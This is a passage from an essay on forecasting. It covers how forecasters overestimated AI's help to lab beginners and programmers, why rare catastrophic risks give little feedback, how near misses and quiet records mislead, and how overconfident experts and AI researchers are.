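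The forecasters also overestimated how well beginners would do without AI, which is a mistake about people, and how well they would do with it. The trial plainly refutes the forecast that 27% of the AI users would succeed, which would have meant about 21 successes, but it does not refute the forecast that AI would roughly double a beginner's chances. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by two and a half.

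Hong and colleagues had themselves planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the real rates were so low, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks in the trial put the benefit of AI at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' medians imply almost the same ratio, although their forecasts of the success rates were the furthest off. (The ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any one forecaster believed.)

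Other results also suggest a modest benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 69% of participants with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and that the AI group did better on all but one of the intermediate steps. It also notes that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. So the trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models gave no large benefit, but it does little to rule out a modest one.

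### A small change in the estimated danger

Parry and colleagues surveyed the forecasters again three months later, after telling them the trial's results. They asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their probability, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

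Such a small revision is reasonable because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and help for beginners has little bearing on accidents at professional laboratories. The forecasters did see some connection, since their median rose to 0.7% when they imagined a later trial in which 25% of AI users succeeded, compared with 5% of those without AI.

The median of 0.3% they started from is more surprising, because o3 had already matched the virologists when this panel made its first forecasts. The earlier panel had also estimated 0.3% without assuming such a result, but had said the result would raise the risk to 1.5%. The panels and the exact questions differed, and AI companies had tightened their safeguards in the meantime, so the comparison is loose. It still suggests that forecasters gave the test result more weight when it was hypothetical than after it had happened.

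### Programmers who expected to save time

A trial in software development found a similar overestimate of AI's benefits. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task.

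The programmers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Specialists in economics had predicted a saving of 39% and specialists in machine learning 38%, even though the researchers had given them a detailed description of the trial. Even afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

METR, which had run this trial, began another in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that in the new trial AI reduced the returning programmers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

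METR considers these figures very weak evidence, and probably too low, because enthusiasm for AI skewed the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and some people refused to take part. Others were probably put off by the lower pay, which fell from $150 an hour to $50.

The 18% saving in the second trial is close to the 24% that programmers had wrongly predicted for the tools of early 2025. If the newer figure is roughly right, their forecast was less than a year too early, which is a much smaller mistake than predicting a benefit that never comes. The programmers also seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the second trial by the blogger TFD (2026), estimates a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks for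 which the programmers had predicted a large saving.

### What a test score leaves out

The usual explanation for these results is that a test measures one step in a longer process. A question on the virology test already contains the facts an expert thought relevant, but a beginner at a laboratory bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge whether the answer makes sense, and then apply it by hand.

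Suppose a job has three steps, and a beginner has a 60% chance of completing the first, 20% the second and 50% the third. The chance of finishing the job is the product, 6%. An AI system that makes the first step certain raises it only to 10%, because the other two steps are as hard as before. Someone who saw only the system's effect on the first step would expect a much larger improvement.

Some of a model's measured ability is lost before anyone enters a laboratory. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% on the virology test on their own, while beginners who took it with AI's help scored 28%. The beginners may have had older models, which would explain some of the difference, but many probably failed to get good answers from the AI or to trust the ones they got. AI still helped beginners in a study cited by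 *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet, a result the review contrasts with the laboratory trial.

Participants in that trial also had trouble using AI. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI users never uploaded a picture to the models, and that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Demonstrations may teach manual skills better than text does. Professional scientists may face a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

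A rival explanation is that the AI's advice was wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task that began with a choice they could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the AI users as having chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone on to use a plan that could have worked, and that the AI had often misled the rest. Twelve of the 29 completed the task, a success rate of 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original count of 56. People who chose well were probably also more skilled with their hands, so the 41% may overstate the manual skill of the whole group. Even so, lack of manual skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to.

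The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If beginners failed because they lacked hands-on skill, a model that scores higher will not help them much. If they failed because of bad advice, better models should help, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Under either explanation, the score on the virology test was a poor guide to how beginners would fare.

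For the programmers, the missing steps include fitting new code into a large project and getting it past a reviewer. Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI made people 21% and 56% faster, but on artificial tasks, which in the 56% case meant writing a very basic web server. Their own participants worked on projects that averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, but code review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster than the gains.

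### How general is the pattern?

Two trials and one virology test are limited evidence for a general rule. People also hear about them partly because their results were surprising, as with the famous wrong forecasts about flight and nuclear power.

Forecasters also overestimate effects when there are no test scores to mislead them. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters, on average, expect larger effects from social science experiments than the experiments find. People who hear about an intervention may picture it working. If so, the forecasts for the laboratory trial would have been too high even if AI had never taken a virology test, and the explanation about missing steps would account for only part of the error.

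Both tendencies have exceptions. Forecasts of most AI test scores for 2025 were about right, and forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low, even though revenue is a real-world effect. Customers can pay for AI as soon as they find it useful for something, whereas making a virus requires success at every step. Overestimates may therefore be most likely for harms that depend on a long chain of steps. This hypothesis fits the cases so far, but nobody has tested it.

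The evidence better supports the narrower claim that forecasters underestimate the delay between a high test score and its practical effect. The virology result came years before they expected, but the large benefit to beginners that they expected in 2025 did not appear. A forecaster who corrects only the first error will predict danger too early, and one who corrects only the second may be unprepared when better models supply some of the missing steps.

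### Newer models

Evidence about effects also arrives late. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that the trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. He also warns that a trial can understate what AI makes possible, since participants may be slow to learn to use AI and outside developers need months to build tools around a new model.

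Test designers are trying to make their tests more like real work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests that use charts and images chosen for publication may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. A better score on such tasks would not show what a beginner could do with the answers.

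The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the AI developer Reflection in November, describes a later trial in which beginners wrote plans but did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither its own model, Beam, nor a rival, Kimi K3, gave them material help. But the trial was small, and one participant's result was an outlier. It was also designed to compare the two models with each other, so it cannot show how either compares with the internet alone. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

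Parry and colleagues have collected forecasts for a repeat of the Active Site trial. Having seen the first result, the median forecaster expected 7% of AI users to succeed with 2026 models, and 11% if someone ran the trial in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a trial of that size. Forecasters who had expected 27% now predicted almost no change from the first result. If the newer models give beginners better advice, as Rodriguez and colleagues found, these forecasts could be too low.

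## Why does experience fail to correct these forecasts?

The forecasters who expected too many beginners to succeed in the laboratory learned the results within months, and their forecasts for the next trial were much lower. Most people who become good at forecasting learn this way, by making predictions, seeing what happens and trying again. But someone who estimates the chance of an engineered pandemic may spend a whole career without learning whether any of their estimates were good. Years without such a pandemic can also mislead them, because those years are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

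### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitive judgment failed, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they mostly agree. They argue that intuition becomes skilled only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable clues and people can learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a broad consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specific conditions.

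Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, because infections produce real signs and the nurses see enough sick babies to learn them. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how, but researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults.

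Stock traders lack reliable clues, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have moved it. Firefighters lack practice with skyscraper fires in which the heat shielding around the building's supports is unexpectedly damaged, since few have faced one. In both cases, people may still feel sure of themselves. Feedback may fail to reduce such confidence even when it is available. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he could predict how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate.

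In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) looked for features of a task that allow expertise to develop. According to Kahneman and Klein, he found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at only some of their tasks. The table applies several of Shanteau's features to two forecasting tasks.

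| Feature that favours skill | Rain tomorrow | An engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| The task repeats | Every day | Few or no past cases |
| Feedback is available | Within a day | Perhaps never |
| The subject is a thing, not human behaviour | The atmosphere | Attackers, laboratory staff and governments |
| The subject stays still | No | No |
| People can analyse it objectively | Tested computer models | Models with many guessed inputs |

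Weather forecasters can learn from experience even though weather changes constantly, mainly because they make many forecasts and soon see the results. If it rains on 20% of the days that a forecaster rated at 10%, she can notice within a few years. Someone who gives a pandemic a 10% chance of happening by 2050 may have to wait until then for a single result.

### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if it gives people plentiful and accurate feedback, and wicked if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In one example, quoted in the blog post *Is teaching a wicked game*, a meteorologist works in a kind environment because she soon finds out how accurate her forecasts were. He illustrated a wicked one with the story of a New York physician in the early 20th century who was famous for spotting typhoid before the symptoms appeared.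 The physician felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands and so infected them with the disease he was predicting, and each new case made him more confident.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes kind from wicked environments by comparing the cases people learn from with the cases they must predict. Random differences between the two add noise but leave the environment kind, while systematic differences make it wicked. In a wicked environment, seeing more cases may not improve predictions. For example, a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never sees how the others would have performed, however many people the firm hires.

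Specialists in engineered pandemics learn from natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and a few small attacks. The event they have to forecast might involve a new pathogen and people trying to evade every known defence, so even specialists with an excellent understanding of the past cases could get it wrong.

The theory is about intuition, but engineers do not estimate the risk of a reactor accident by intuition alone. If they have records of how often a pump and its backup each fail, they can use them to calculate how often both will fail together. But someone still has to judge whether the calculation includes every way the system could fail, and that judgment gets little feedback.

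### How little a quiet record proves

The amount that anyone can learn from an uneventful record follows from a short calculation. Suppose a disaster has the same probability p every year, and the years are independent. The chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest risk that is still compatible with the record at the usual 95% level, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

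The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30 quiet years the upper bound is 9.5% a year, so a technology that has caused no disasters in that time could still have a nearly one in ten chance of causing one next year. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 quiet years, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The bound is the highest risk consistent with the record, and the real risk may be far lower. Someone with other reasons to think a technology is safe can still think so after 30 quiet years, but those years alone are weak evidence of safety. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same. If a technology becomes more powerful or more widely available, its early quiet years are even weaker evidence about the current risk.

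Engineers can gather experience faster if they have many copies of the same machine. In one year, 400 similar reactors build up 400 years of operating experience, and airlines complete millions of flights. Nobody can pool records this way for a catastrophe that affects the whole world, because there is only one world to observe.

Scores for accuracy are just as uninformative. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%. Their penalties are as follows (with natural logarithms):

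| | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, quiet year | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Logarithmic score, quiet year | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Logarithmic score, total for 30 quiet years | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Logarithmic score, year with a disaster | 4.6 | 6.9 |

Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of a disaster at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. Thirty years without a disaster are only 1.3 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one. It would take about 254 such years for that ratio to reach ten, whereas a single disaster is ten times as likely under the higher forecast. If the true risk is 1%, there is a 74% chance that 30 years will pass without a disaster. The forecaster who said 0.1% would then have the better score, despite understating the risk tenfold, and colleagues would probably conclude that the other forecaster had worried too much.

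### Near misses that look like successes

Smaller events could provide some of the missing feedback. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) uses "near miss" to mean a good outcome that depended on chance. Near misses are more common than disasters and can expose a weakness before it kills anyone, but people often find them comforting.

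Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one who failed, even though only luck had prevented a failure. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss made riskier choices than people who didn't.

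In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, near misses mainly made the situation feel less dangerous. People did not necessarily calculate a lower probability of failure. An organization may therefore keep the same estimate in its documents while its managers act as though the risk had fallen. The experiments are stronger evidence that near misses distort decisions than that they distort numerical forecasts.

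How people interpret a near miss also matters. *Interpreting near misses* (Sandman, 2014), a column for industrial hygienists, summarizes research by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin. When people heard a near miss described as a success for the safety measures, they took far fewer precautions afterwards. When the description stressed luck, which was meant to alarm them, they took only about as many precautions as people who had heard of no near miss.

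Airlines show a similar weakness, even though they pay unusually close attention to near misses. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied American commercial aviation, where the risk had fallen to 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports that airlines improved their procedures after accidents, including those of other airlines, but after near misses only when the danger was obvious. They could overlook near misses of a type that had never led to an accident, which may be the most useful for anticipating a new kind of accident.

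#### The space shuttle

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a slower version of this error at NASA. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and on some early flights hot gas eroded them, which the design did not allow for. Engineers studied each case, tried to fix it and approved the next launch. The shuttle kept returning, so the fixes seemed to work and NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. On a cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed and Challenger's crew of seven died.

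Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, meaning that departures from a standard gradually become part of normal practice. At every review, officials compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted rather than with the original design. Each step was small, so nobody had to decide openly to abandon the old standard. After Challenger, NASA similarly came to accept that foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank, until a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

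The physicist Richard Feynman criticized this reasoning in an appendix to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. He compared it to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. The erosion showed that the joint was behaving in a way nobody fully understood, so it might behave worse next time. The 24 shuttle flights before the accident, none of them fatal, were also too few to rule out a risk as high as 12% per flight.

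#### When reassurance is reasonable

Vaughan's cases are vivid partly because readers know how they ended. Anomalies were common on the shuttle, and most did not lead to its loss. Sandman warns that after an accident, investigators who look for earlier near misses nearly always find some, but rarely check whether equipment that didn't fail had just as many.

He also argues that it can be rational to find a near miss reassuring. Safety professionals usually know roughly how often a particular kind of incident becomes an accident, so for them more incidents mean more danger. Other people often don't know that rate. If they have seen a tank "almost explode" hundreds of times, they may reasonably conclude that the safety measures work.

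This argument is right about each incident, but it is less reassuring about the total risk. Suppose a plant has ten near misses a year for ten years, and none becomes an accident. By the 3/n rule, the chance that a near miss leads to an accident could still be as high as about 3%. That allows an average of 0.3 accidents a year, the same limit that ten years without an accident would give if nobody had recorded the near misses. The hundred near misses therefore add no evidence of safety beyond the lack of accidents, and they should worry anyone who has independent reasons to think that such incidents often end badly.

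Experience with one hazard can also falsely reassure people about another. Sandman gives the example of nurses who have often broken infection-control rules without anyone falling ill, and who learn that they can break the rules safely. That may be true for the usual infections, but the same lapses could be deadly when a patient has Ebola.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can look like a false alarm because people acted on it and prevented the outcome it predicted, as with the COVID-19 forecasts that led to lockdowns. A forecaster can also cause the outcomes that seem to prove him right, as the physician with the unwashed hands did.

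The best-known dispute of this kind is about the "millennium bug", or Y2K. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Some experts warned of failures in banking, power and transport, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. When the date came, very little went wrong. Programmers who had worked on the problem said they had prevented a disaster, while sceptics said there had never been much danger.

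The quiet New Year of 2000 did little to settle whether the Y2K repairs had been needed, because both sides had expected it. Suppose a believer in the danger gave the repairs a 90% chance of preventing serious disruption, while a sceptic put the chance of avoiding it at 99% with or without repairs. The quiet New Year was then only 1.1 times as likely on the sceptic's view as on the believer's.

Countries and small businesses that did little Y2K repair work offer a more informative comparison. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that they suffered few serious problems, and concluded that much of the expensive work elsewhere had been unnecessary. Defenders of the work reply that these countries and businesses relied less on computers and used software already repaired by suppliers in better-prepared countries. If so, their experience does not show what would have happened elsewhere without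 the repairs.

Quiggin's comparison is still good evidence against the most extreme predictions, which implied that poorly prepared countries would suffer badly, but it does not prove that the bug was harmless. At a hospital in Sheffield, England, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the date change, and more than 150 of them received wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. Many more errors like this could have occurred if nobody had looked for them.

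When a danger threatens the whole world, there may be no group without precautions to compare with. If every government tightens its controls on dangerous pathogens and no engineered pandemic follows, sceptics and supporters can go on disagreeing about whether the controls mattered. Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving separate probabilities for what will happen with and without the precautions, although people will observe only one of the two cases.

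### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

The historical record can't include events that would have left nobody to record them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on that record will therefore underestimate the most destructive risks. Its main examples are natural, including asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of suffering a certain catastrophe, and it strikes 500 of them. If observers survive or later evolve on only 10% of the planets struck, 50 of those planets will have observers, as will all 500 that escaped. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, will have the catastrophe in their past. If their inhabitants pooled their records and took 9% as the risk, their estimate would be too low by a factor of more than five.

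Teruji Thomas rejects this argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He agrees that people could not discover such a catastrophe in their own past, but denies that this biases their estimates as survivorship bias does. The dispute is about whether survival itself counts as evidence of safety. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet with a clear record want to know whether the risk was 50% or 10%. A planet is 1.8 times as likely to be inhabited and have a clear record if the risk was 10%, so their situation raises the odds of the lower figure by that factor. If they take their own existence for granted and consider only the clear record, the factor falls to 1.09, because nearly all inhabited planets have a clear record in either case.

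A thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie suggests that evidence can be informative even if people were bound to observe it. A prisoner faces a firing squad of 50 expert marksmen, and all of them miss. The prisoner would not have lived to observe any other result, but it would be odd to conclude that there was nothing to explain. Perhaps the marksmen missed on purpose. Some philosophers still argue that people should ignore evidence they were bound to observe, but Leslie's example seems to me a strong case against that view.

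Whether past survival counts as evidence of safety matters less for technological risks than the attention to the question might suggest. The supposed bias from seeing only histories with survivors is large only when a disaster would almost certainly leave no observers. If there had been a 50% chance of a major nuclear war since 1945, and a 90% chance that people would survive such a war to study it, then 47% of the histories with survivors would include the war, which is close to the true 50%. The short record is a much bigger problem. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, about 80 years without such a war are compatible with a risk of up to 3.7% a year.

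### Does short-run practice carry over?

If the events give too little feedback, forecasters could practise on questions that resolve within months, and some of the skill should plausibly carry over. Someone who learns that they are right only 85% of the time when they say they are "99% sure" may also be overconfident on long-run questions. Practice also teaches people to look up base rates, consider other outcomes and change their minds in small steps.

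Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for a professional to be skilled at some tasks and poor at closely related ones. Weather forecasters, for instance, do better with ordinary temperatures and rain than with hail. An auditor who is good at checking unpaid bills may be much worse at noticing fraud. Kahneman argues that this can make people overconfident. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments but very little on long-term ones, and success with short-term judgments may persuade them and their clients that they are also good at long-term ones.

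Kahneman and Klein call long-range political forecasting impossible because large historical developments are too complex. This conclusion seems too strong, since they base it on Tetlock's 2005 study, which had few forecasts of ten years or more to grade. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) later graded forecasts of up to 25 years in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. As the forecast period lengthened, accuracy also fell faster for borders, where specialists had no advantage in the short run. This suggests that short-run results can help identify subjects on which longer forecasts deserve some trust. But forecasters had past cases to learn from on both subjects, including a few countries that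 had already built nuclear weapons.

The superforecasters' results on the laboratory trial question are weak evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. But that question resolved within months, so the results do not show whether the skill extends to distant events. In the XPT, forecasters' short-run accuracy was not clearly linked to their estimates of long-run risk.

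Simulations offer another kind of practice. Hogarth and colleagues describe experiments in which people watched the outcomes of a random process one after another, and then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. A simulator could show a forecaster thousands of years of reactor operation in an afternoon and demonstrate how often a 1% risk produces no accident for decades. But whoever builds the simulator has to supply the probability of an accident, so the forecaster would learn how a given risk behaves without learning how large the real one is.

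## How overconfident are experts, and does expertise help?

Forecasters who rarely learn the outcome also rarely learn that they were overconfident. To find out how common overconfidence is, psychologists mostly use questions whose answers they can look up. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish three kinds. A student who thinks he got five answers right on a quiz, when he got three, has overestimated his performance. A student who thinks she came top, when half the class beat her, has ranked herself too high. The third kind, overprecision, is being too sure that a belief is correct. If 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above five, the group is overprecise, even though those 20 underestimated their scores.

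Overprecision is the kind of overconfidence that matters most for forecasts of risk. If a reactor engineer puts the chance of an accident between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, regulators need to know how often ranges like hers contain the true value. How she ranks herself among her colleagues makes little difference to the public.

### Ranges that miss

In the standard test, people give a range that they are 90% sure contains a numerical fact, such as the length of the Nile. If they judge their own knowledge well, about 90% of their ranges will contain the true answer. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa made this method famous with experiments on students, published in 1982. According to Moore and Healy, 90% ranges in those experiments and later studies contained the right answer less than half the time.

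Ten questions can be enough for this test to show that someone is overconfident. A person whose 90% ranges contain the right answer 90% of the time has only about a 1 in 600 chance of missing five or more of ten unrelated questions.

The errors are worst at the extremes. When people give a range that should contain the answer half the time, 55% to 75% of the answers typically fall outside it. When they give a range that should contain the answer 98% of the time, 20% to 45% fall outside, at least ten times the expected 2%. This is a bad sign for forecasts of disasters, because disasters usually lie at the edge of what people think possible.

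Many other studies ask people to choose between two answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and to say how sure they are. Confidence exceeds accuracy here too. But unlike questions that ask for a range, this format cannot separate overprecision from overestimation, because a person who is too sure of each answer will also overestimate their total score.

### Errors in careful science

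Results from trivia questions may not apply to professionals working in their own field. The history of physics offers a tougher test. Physicists publish each measurement of a constant, such as the speed of light, with an estimate of its likely error, and later measurements with better instruments show roughly how large the error was. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined old measurements and recommended values and found that the stated errors were consistently too small. It compares this with the overconfidence psychologists find in laboratory studies.

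New results in physics often landed outside the error bars of the old ones. The measure was the share of new results that lay more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one, where a standard deviation is the typical size of an error. If the errors followed the normal (bell-shaped) curve and physicists had stated their size correctly, only about 2% of new results would lie that far away.

Physicists can estimate random error well by repeating a measurement, but repetition does not reveal a fault in the equipment. Henrion and Fischhoff point out that allowing for such faults takes judgment. Physicists' judgment turned out to be too optimistic.

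Physicists were still very good at measuring. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the modern one, an error of less than 0.006%. Expertise can make an estimate far more accurate without making the expert equally good at judging how wrong it might be.

### When large misses are common

Assuming the wrong shape for the distribution of errors distorts the estimated chance of an extreme result much more than underestimating the typical error does. According to *Not Normal* (2016), a paper on scientific uncertainty, particle physicists take a discovery seriously only if, without new physics, the result would be less likely than one five standard deviations from the mean. Under a normal curve, an error at least that large, in either direction, should occur about once in 1.7 million measurements.

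Suppose, however, that one measurement in ten has a hidden fault that makes its real standard deviation five times the stated one. For those measurements, a miss of at least five stated standard deviations is a miss of at least one real standard deviation, which happens 32% of the time. The overall chance of such a miss is then about 3%, more than 50,000 times what the normal curve implies. Statisticians call a distribution like this thick-tailed.

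The physicist Alexander Shlyakhter looked for thick tails in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (1994) by comparing stated and actual errors in physical measurements, national population projections and projections for the American energy sector. The frequency of large errors followed an exponential curve, which falls much more slowly than the normal curve, and he fitted its slope to past errors.

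A single number, u, can describe how badly people underestimate their own errors, with 0 giving the normal curve. If u is at least 1, the chance of a miss of x or more stated standard deviations, for x of 3 or more, is approximately

e^(−x / (0.7u + 0.6)).

Past errors put u at about 1 for physical constants and about 3 for population and energy projections, which gives these chances:

| Size of miss, in stated standard deviations | Normal curve | Physical constants (u = 1) | Population and energy (u = 3) |
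|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.27% | 10% | 33% |
| 4 or more | 0.006% | 4.6% | 23% |
| 5 or more | 0.00006% | 2.1% | 16% |

A planner might forecast that electricity demand will be 100 units, with a standard deviation of 5, and build enough power stations for 115 units. If the normal curve is right, demand will exceed capacity in about one such case in 740. If the forecast is as unreliable as past energy projections, and misses are equally likely in both directions, demand will exceed capacity in about one case in six.

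*Quantifying the credibility of energy projections from trends in past data* (Shlyakhter, Kammen and colleagues, 1994) checked forecasts for more than 170 energy-producing or energy-consuming sectors of the American economy. The normal curve again failed to predict how often extreme outcomes occurred. Triangular distributions, which analysts define by choosing a lowest, most likely and highest value, did even worse because they assign zero probability to anything outside that range.

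The failures were probably less independent than these results suggest. All 170 sectors belong to one economy, so a single oil shock or recession could upset many of the forecasts at once. Projections also often give a high case and a low case without a probability, so the grader has to decide how sure the forecasters meant to be. Neither problem reduces the planner's need for spare capacity, because one shock could make every forecast wrong at once.

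Past errors also cannot fully determine how thick the tail is. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, offers a second family of curves, the Lévy stable distributions, whose tails are usually thicker than an exponential's. If a miss of five standard deviations has a 1% chance, a miss of ten has a 0.01% chance on a simple exponential curve, but a 0.33% chance on a curve where doubling the distance divides the chance by three. Few records of past errors are long enough to distinguish the two curves, and a forecaster of an unprecedented event has no such record.

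### Political experts

Philip Tetlock tested experts' forecasts about politics and economics, where there is less to calculate than in measurements or energy projections. Starting in the mid-1980s, he recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on these subjects, and by 2003 they had given him more than 80,000 probability estimates.

The experts were badly calibrated. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not. Simple rules that extended recent trends were more accurate than the experts. Specialists were also hardly more accurate than well-informed people forecasting outside their own field, so knowledge beyond a modest level did little to improve forecasts.

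The experts' style of reasoning mattered more than their knowledge. Tetlock measured it with a questionnaire and borrowed two labels from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most events with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many ideas and readily admit exceptions. The foxes were better calibrated, partly because they gave fewer extreme probabilities. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities. An expert with one theory and a lot of knowledge can probably find a fact to support almost anything the theory predicts.

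Foxes still scored better than hedgehogs, though by less, after Tetlock adjusted his scores for several defences of extreme forecasts. One defence was that someone who warns loudly of every possible war may accept many false alarms to catch the real one. But when Tetlock asked people to imagine many detailed scenarios, the foxes were more likely to find all of them plausible, and their probabilities could add up to well over 100%. Anyone who assesses new technologies by writing scenarios risks the same error.

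Other experts judge their own knowledge well. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts Tetlock's experts with weather forecasters, whose stated confidence can be taken at face value. The article argues that nobody can tell which kind of expert they are dealing with unless the expert states a level of confidence and someone checks it against events. Weather forecasters have passed that check, but the virologists who overestimated how well beginners would do in the laboratory trial are a reason not to assume that specialists in other fields would pass it too.

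### The dates AI researchers give

Some experts' forecasts look unreliable long before the outcome is known, because they are inconsistent with each other. The clearest example comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks some of them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asks others the same question about every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the answers should be close.

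The group ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says researchers now see a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks by 2042 and all occupations by 2098. The table also includes the two earlier rounds, taken from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

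| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap | Ratio of the two waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The wait for all occupations is still about four times the wait for all tasks. The gap has nearly halved, but both dates have moved closer to the present, so the smaller gap does not necessarily mean that researchers are becoming more consistent.

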